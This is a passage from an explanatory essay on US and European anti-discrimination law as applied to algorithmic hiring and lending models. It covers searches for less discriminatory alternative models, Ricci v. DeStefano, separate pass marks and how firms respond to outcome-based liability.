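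The paper's main contribution is a rule for when a firm should stop training new models in search of a smaller gap. The firm compares the cost of training another model with the value it places on narrowing the gap. If a model costs $500 to train and the firm values each percentage point at $10,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.05 points. The firm can't know the expected gain, but it can use the paper's method to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability, and it could show that limit to a court. In the experiments, the true gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models.

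The firm decides how much to value a smaller gap, so a firm that values it little can stop early and still get a certificate. Hays and colleagues point out that a court could infer from the stopping point how little the firm valued the reduction. Their certificate also covers only one training procedure. Retraining the same model 1,000 times does not show whether different inputs would have worked better.

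*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more conclusive search, but only for linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a simple scorecard does. The method either finds a linear model that has a smaller gap and meets the lender's requirements, or proves that none exists. The proof applies only to the data the lender supplied, and a more flexible model might still do better.

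*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for regulators who have only a limited sample. The test assumes that no better alternative exists and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the sample may be too small to reveal one, so a lender shouldn't present the result as proof that its model is the fairest available.

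### What "equally effective" means

Courts have never settled how good an alternative must be. Justice O'Connor wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that it must be equally effective, taking cost into account, but only three other justices joined that part of her opinion. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, but Congress then told courts to disregard that decision on this point. Since then some courts have required an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested that a "comparably effective" one is enough. Black and colleagues think Congress's reaction shows that an alternative needn't perform identically and may cost the employer something.

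*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three recurring working rules that lenders have developed for accepting an alternative model. Some lenders accept one that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, and some accept one within the current model's margin of error. Others accept a less accurate model if it still beats the version they used before. The third rule is appealing because a lender that did good business with its previous model can hardly claim that all of the current model's improvement is necessary.

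Tolerating a one-point loss of accuracy can cost a lender a little or a lot, depending on the mistakes. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays a $10,000 loan and loses all $10,000 when one defaults. Among 1,000 applicants, a one-point loss of accuracy means 10 more mistakes. Refusing 10 more applicants who would have repaid costs the bank $10,000 in profit, while lending to 10 more who default costs it $100,000. Gillis and colleagues therefore require that an alternative be no worse on either kind of mistake. This protects the lender's profits but rules out more alternatives, and Black and colleagues warn that a firm could keep adding requirements until none is left. They would require the firm to justify its definition of performance as part of proving business necessity.

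The dispute over Upstart, an online lender, shows that the tolerance for lost performance can decide whether an alternative model is acceptable. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that it approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor then tried different inputs and settings and found several models with smaller gaps. Their performance was within the margin of error of Upstart's model, so the monitor considered them good enough. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." Black and colleagues report that the two sides never agreed on how to compare the models.

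For an employer that asks a general-purpose language model to rate CVs, the obvious alternatives are easy to try: a different instruction, a different model or CVs without names. But if the employer has never checked its current ratings against performance, neither side can show that an alternative is equally effective. The lack of evidence ought to count against the employer first, because it has to show business necessity before the plaintiff has to propose an alternative.

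### Judging an alternative in hindsight

A plaintiff who sees the employer's data can produce an alternative that only looks perfect. Suppose the hospital built its model on past workers' records and then used it on 1,000 applicants. The plaintiff's expert could write a rule that passes every past worker who did well, rejects every one who didn't, and passes all 1,000 applicants. The rule would be 100% accurate on the old records and show no gap among the applicants, but the hospital couldn't use it to choose between them because it passes everyone.

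No judge would accept that rule. Laufer and colleagues use a similar example to show that good results on existing data aren't enough, since a very flexible model can do much the same thing less obviously by memorising its data. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they have kept aside, but by the time of a trial the plaintiff's expert may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how the alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future, and be more sceptical if it is much more complex than the firm's own model.

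Hindsight can also be unfair to the firm. Suppose the hospital picked at random between two models that looked identical during development, and the one it passed over would have had a smaller gap among the people who actually applied. The hospital could not have known this. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should use only the data available before deployment to judge whether a firm did wrong, but that all the data are relevant to what it should do next. Title VII's wording partly fits this division, because an employer is liable at this step only if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative. A hospital that switched once it saw the evidence could argue that it had never refused.

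If a firm considered a fairer model and rejected it, Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use that model as evidence against the firm. But when Laufer and colleagues searched among 100 models of the most useful type, the one they chose had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. So even a firm that searches honestly will usually reject some model that later looks better. The rejected model is much stronger evidence if the firm's own tests had already shown that it was fairer and just as accurate.

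### Who has to search

Since 1991, Title VII has required the plaintiff to demonstrate the less discriminatory alternative. This is hard for her because, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out, the simplest searches require the trained model or much of its training data. So the advantage Kim and Eisler see in testable alternatives depends on access. Even Upstart's monitor, which had the company's cooperation, needed most of two years, and by then Upstart had changed its model.

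Black and colleagues would make a firm search for alternatives before it uses a model. They argue that a model can't be "necessary" if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally good one with a smaller gap, so proving business necessity should include proving that it looked. Some older authorities support them. A federal appeals court took this view in 1971, and the 1978 guidelines include a search for alternatives in the employer's duty to validate a test. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), another appeals court treated the lack of alternatives as part of what the employer must prove.

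The statute is a serious obstacle to this reading. Congress dealt with alternatives in a separate clause and put the burden of proving them on the plaintiff, so a judge who made the employer prove that none exist as part of business necessity would make that clause nearly redundant. The practical argument for moving the burden is stronger than the legal one, and a legislature could make the change directly. Black and colleagues also recommend including the duty in new AI laws, under which a firm whose audit finds a gap would otherwise not have to do anything further.

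Some lenders already search for less discriminatory models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study by the advocacy group Upturn and several academics, draws on 35 interviews with people who work on fair lending. Many said their firms would look for an alternative if a model failed the firm's own test for disparate impact. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Other firms did much less, and one participant complained that regulators had given no "concrete, crispy, guidance". The CFPB used to encourage these searches, but since it removed disparate impact from Regulation B, lenders outside the mortgage business have had less reason to run them. A firm that searches must consider whether choosing a model for its smaller gap could itself count as discrimination.

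## Whether outcome liability leads to decisions by group

A firm that adopts a model because it has a smaller gap between groups has paid attention to race or sex. Opponents of disparate impact argue that the doctrine pushes firms to go much further and weigh race or sex in their decisions, because a firm that can lose a lawsuit over a gap will want to close it and this is the quickest way. If they are right, firms will avoid disparate impact by engaging in disparate treatment.

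A quota would be a poor defence against disparate impact claims. It exposes the employer to disparate treatment claims, and under *Connecticut v. Teal*, equal numbers at the end of a hiring process don't excuse a screening step with an unjustified disparate impact. But an employer worried about liability may still find it cheaper to adjust its hiring numbers than to validate its tests.

### The New Haven firefighters

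The main authority for this charge is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to design the exams. The consultant studied the work of serving officers and included extra minority firefighters in the study so that the exams wouldn't favour white candidates by accident.

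White candidates still did better. On the captain exam, 64% of them passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rates were 58.1% for white candidates, 31.6% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, only the top scorers could fill the 15 vacancies, and none of the top scorers was Black. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city threw out the results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exams sued.

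The firefighters won by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the city had rejected the results because the high scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid excuse. Fear of a disparate impact claim could be an excuse, but only if the employer had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The firefighters had wanted to require an actual violation, which the Court thought would bring voluntary compliance "to a near standstill". The Court also rejected the city's argument that good faith should be enough, because it thought that standard would produce "a *de facto* quota system".

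In Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court found that New Haven lacked strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate impact if it used the results of its firefighter promotion exams. The exams' adverse impact ratios were 0.59 or lower, far below the four-fifths threshold, but a gap like that is only enough to begin a case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

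The Supreme Court decided the case under Title VII and left open whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Equal Protection Clause. Justice Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that this only postponed "the evil day". In his view, disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers act on the racial results of their policies, and Congress can't order private employers to do what the government may not do itself.

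### Safeguards in 2015, new pressure in 2023

Six years later, the Supreme Court kept disparate impact in *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a case about how a state agency allocated tax credits for low-income housing. The majority warned that if a gap between groups were enough for liability, defendants might adopt quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. It therefore required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the gap, and told judges to dismiss weak claims early. Defendants must be able to explain the valid interests behind their policies. If a defendant loses, the judge should focus on ending the offending practice, and any further measures should be race-neutral where possible.

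These safeguards reduce the pressure on a firm that has a good reason for its model. They help a firm less if it doesn't know whether it has such a reason, such as an employer that has never checked its language model's ratings against job performance.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two universities violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI by the way they considered applicants' race, as the law review comment *The Goose and the Gander* explains. The case wasn't about disparate impact, and a university that gives an applicant credit for her race is doing something quite different from an employer that compares two models. But the majority warned universities against restoring the old system by other means, because "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly" (quoted in Discourse Magazine's *The End of Race Preference in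 College Admissions?*). Read broadly, that warning could cover a neutral rule that someone chose for its racial effects. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on the decision, along with *Callais*, in its June 2026 opinion.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose an insurance company is building a model to select claims handlers. The company has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group could do the job well.

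The company could start by counting how many people the model selects from each group. The outcome-based standard makes this almost unavoidable, since the company can't justify or narrow a gap it hasn't measured. Legislators also favor this approach. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, examined 44 American bills aimed at AI bias and found that about 82% regulated a system's outputs, typically by requiring tests or audits.

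Counting outcomes by group is also safe under the reason-based standard, because it doesn't treat any applicant worse. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that the racial gap in exam results had "compelled" New Haven "to take a hard look at the examinations". In *Inclusive Communities*, it said that "mere awareness of race" doesn't invalidate an effort to solve a problem. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the EEOC's guidelines make employers study the racial effects of nearly everything they do. But it accepts statistics as evidence of intent, so it has little basis for objecting when a firm collects them.

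### Choosing the model with the smaller gap

The company now compares two models. Model 1 relies partly on the reputation of an applicant's university, and Model 2 uses a short work exercise instead. The company could also keep Model 1 and set a different pass mark for each group:

| Option | Selected from A | Selected from B | Capable people selected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, pass mark of 70 for everyone | 60 | 40 | 80 | 160 of 200 |
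| Model 2, pass mark of 70 for everyone | 50 | 50 | 80 | 160 of 200 |
| Model 1, pass marks of 75 for A and 65 for B | 50 | 50 | 80 | 160 of 200 |

Model 2 and the separate pass marks produce the same selection rates with the same accuracy, so no one could tell them apart from the outcomes alone.

The two models differ in how they treat an individual. With separate pass marks, the company rejects a group A applicant who scores 72 but would have accepted her with the same score in group B, so her group is a but-for cause of the rejection. Under Model 2 everyone needs 70, so changing only her group would not change the decision.

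At least ten people in group A whom Model 1 would have selected miss out under Model 2, which the company chose because of its results by group. One of them could argue that she lost her place because of race. Her argument fails if a court imagines changing only her own race, but it may succeed if the court imagines reversing the racial pattern that led the company to prefer Model 2. An employer with 100 vacancies can't avoid such losses, because selecting more people from group B means selecting fewer from group A, but a lender may be able to approve more Black borrowers without refusing any more white ones.

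Under the outcome-based standard, choosing Model 2 is clearly better, and a company that knew about it and kept Model 1 could lose in court. Under the reason-based standard, the best support for choosing Model 2 is the Supreme Court's statement in *Ricci* that Title VII doesn't stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". Black and colleagues would go further and require firms to look for models like Model 2 before deployment.

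Commentators disagree about how long this freedom lasts. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang (2021) describes a strict reading of *Ricci* under which a developer can't correct a gap it discovers after training the model. She traces this reading to an article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues but rejects it, as Pauline Kim had, because the firefighters had spent months and a good deal of money preparing for a particular exam. People whose data are in a training set usually haven't made any such preparations, and users expect firms to revise their software.

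The strict reading also doesn't account for the company's evidence. Under *Ricci*, an employer may act on race if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and it can be liable for refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. New Haven had only a few contradictory remarks about possible alternatives, whereas the insurance company has a tested model that is just as accurate. That looks like the evidence the Court required, so even a switch after deployment may be lawful under Title VII, though the constitutional question would remain. The argument is weaker if a judge thinks the two models' equivalence is debatable.

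### Using group data in training only

A developer could also train a model on data that include race or sex, then remove that information before the model scores anyone, so that applicants with the same file get the same score. This is a legitimate way to narrow a gap under the outcome-based standard, but the reason-based standard may not allow it. Xiang doubts that including a protected trait in training data is disparate treatment by itself, especially when the developer uses it to counteract bias, because disparate treatment depends on intent. A critic would answer that the developer did intend a different result by race.

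Much may depend on how the developer uses the data. Prince and Schwarcz's remedy for proxies and Sharma's adjusted inputs both use group data to reduce the influence of group membership. Xiang favours such uses and thinks courts could recognise them by asking about causes, since the discrimination statutes themselves forbid decisions "because of" a trait.

Another method penalises the model during training for any difference in selection rates. If women score lower on average, the model may close the gap by giving weight to something irrelevant that appears more often on women's CVs, such as membership of a netball club. This raises the scores of all netball players, including men, but doesn't help women who don't play. Although the model has no field for sex, it has learned to use a proxy for it, which would count as using sex itself under the third position on AI discrimination. A developer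 who uses this method should therefore check which inputs gained weight, as well as whether the gap shrank.

### Setting different cut-offs

American law is clearest about separate pass marks. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. A company might argue that its model's score isn't a "test", but setting separate pass marks would still be treating individuals differently by group, and business necessity is no defence to that. The outcome-based standard requires the company to justify or replace a practice. It doesn't require separate pass marks, and equal selection rates are only one possible result.

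In *Ricci*, the city argued that it could have read its rule limiting promotions to the top scorers more loosely, so that more minority candidates would qualify. The looser reading would have applied to everyone, but the Supreme Court held that adopting it in response to the racial results would have violated the ban on adjusting scores by race.

The ban has a drawback when the same score means different things for different groups. In the insurance example, moving the pass marks replaces ten people in group A who scored between 70 and 74 with ten in group B who scored between 65 and 69. Half of the people in each set could do the job well, so Model 1 appears to underrate group B near the pass mark. Xiang cites a study of American college students in which a model that included race predicted better grades for the students it admitted and also admitted more Black students. An American employer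 can't defend separate treatment on this basis and has to find a better measure, such as the work exercise.

### The European line

European courts also object to automatic preferences, but they may be more open to correcting a faulty score. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the case law on positive action, the European term for measures that help disadvantaged groups. In *Kalanke*, a German employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that level. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this unlawful because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy that allowed the employer to choose a male candidate for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

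Separate pass marks that take effect automatically would probably fail these tests if a court treated them as a quota. The idea of equal qualifications is harder to apply to a model. Weerts and colleagues ask whether a woman who scores 0.90 and a man who scores 0.92 are equally qualified, given that both scores are less certain than the decimals suggest.

They argue that some adjustments aren't positive action. If a model measures one group badly or makes more mistakes about it, correcting the fault prevents discrimination and gives nobody a preference. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of Breeze, a dating app that wanted to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. It decided that this wouldn't be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The insurance company could make the same argument if it had good evidence that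 its scores underrated group B. But the company, unlike a dating app, has a fixed number of jobs to fill, and people who lose a job to an adjustment have a stronger complaint than the app's users would.

### Designing a procedure and overturning its results

Those who defend Model 2 distinguish between designing a fair procedure and cancelling results that people have already earned. New Haven's firefighters knew the rules, studied for the exams and then lost their chance of promotion. Nobody has earned a job under a model that the insurance company hasn't used yet. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests that *Ricci* may protect people's reliance on a procedure, and that timing is only a rough guide to whether they have relied on it. On that reading, a firm could correct a model already in use, provided the change affected only future applicants. A company that rescored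 last week's applicants because too few from group B had passed would be doing something much closer to what New Haven did.

Others respond that timing doesn't change the motive. Justice Scalia wrote that an employer who avoids a quota but designs its hiring practices to reach the same numbers is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain". The Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view. Applying the same rule to everyone is not a defense either, because New Haven cancelled every candidate's results, including those of the Black candidates who had passed, and still lost.

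This objection is serious, but it implies that a neutral rule is always unlawful if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and the Supreme Court has so far not accepted that. The majority in *Ricci* approved of "affirmative efforts to ensure that all groups have a fair opportunity to apply". An employer that advertises at more colleges to attract Black applicants is trying to change the racial balance, and the additional applicants make it harder for each white applicant to get the job. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court allowed housing authorities to pursue diversity and reduce racial isolation, as long as their methods are race-neutral.

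The objection would also have the odd effect of letting the insurance company choose between two equally accurate models by tossing a coin or taking the vendor's advice, but not by checking which one turned away fewer capable people from group B. Someone who raises the objection can consistently accept this, because a coin toss ignores race.

Some of the justices who decided *Inclusive Communities* by five votes to four have since left the Court, and *Students for Fair Admissions* gives the objection more weight than it had in 2015. In 2024 the Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, a challenge to a Virginia school board's neutral admissions rules for a selective high school. Opponents claimed that the board had adopted the rules to change the school's racial mix, but an appeals court upheld them. Justice Alito dissented from the refusal, and the Office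 of Legal Counsel cites his dissent. The refusal sets no precedent, so choosing a model for its smaller gap remains lawful on the better reading of *Ricci*, but there is a real risk that the Court will decide otherwise.

### How firms have responded

The claim that outcome liability makes firms decide by race is partly about how firms behave, but the Office of Legal Counsel supports it with court cases and reasoning about incentives, not data on employers. Even New Haven is an uncertain example, because the city may have used the fear of liability as a cover. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, wrote that a jury could have found that the city's real reason was "the desire to placate a politically important racial constituency".

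A better historical example of what critics fear comes from the 1980s, when state employment agencies that referred workers to employers ranked many of them by percentile within their own racial group, so that unequal test results wouldn't produce unequal referrals. Congress passed the ban on adjusted scores partly in response. The episode suggests that the pressure to decide by group can be real, and that a direct ban on adjusting scores can deal with the crudest way of doing so while leaving disparate impact in place.

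In lending, the known responses look more like choosing Model 2. Interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* showed that some lenders pick the fairest of several comparable models. Upstart declined to adopt its monitor's approach, so scrutiny of its gap didn't force the company to close it. These accounts come from a few firms that agreed to be interviewed or monitored, and a lender that used different cut-offs for different groups would have little reason to say so.

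Meta came closer to managing results by group. In 2022 the Justice Department sued the company because its software disproportionately showed housing adverts for mostly Black areas to Black users, and adverts for mostly white areas to white users. Meta settled by adding a second algorithm that rebalances who sees each advert, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts. But the government had accused Meta of intentional discrimination, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of liability for outcomes.

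Xiang reports that developers rarely have demographic data outside fields where the law requires it, and that fear of liability for using such data discourages them from measuring or correcting bias. This fear comes from the disparate treatment standard, and it leaves gaps in outcomes between groups in place.

The recent evidence on hiring tests is mostly consultants' impressions. The labor economists Bloomberg Government interviewed saw less demand for broad audits, but one reported more interest in analyses that combine race, sex and age, including effects on white men. A lawyer who advises employers hadn't noticed a major shift. None of them described how employers had changed their selection decisions, the subject of the dispute.

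In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court observed that decades of disparate impact liability in housing had not produced "dire consequences". This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because few plaintiffs have won such cases and a developer can adjust a model far more easily than a city can redesign an exam.

Since Regulation B changed in July 2026, lenders have faced much less risk of disparate impact liability for car loans than for mortgages. Researchers could compare the two before and after the change. If the racial gap in car loan approvals widened while the mortgage gap stayed the same, that would suggest that liability had kept the car loan gap smaller. To find out why, researchers would also need the lenders' models and cut-offs, because the gap would widen whether lenders had stopped favouring some applicants by race or had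 only stopped looking for fairer models.
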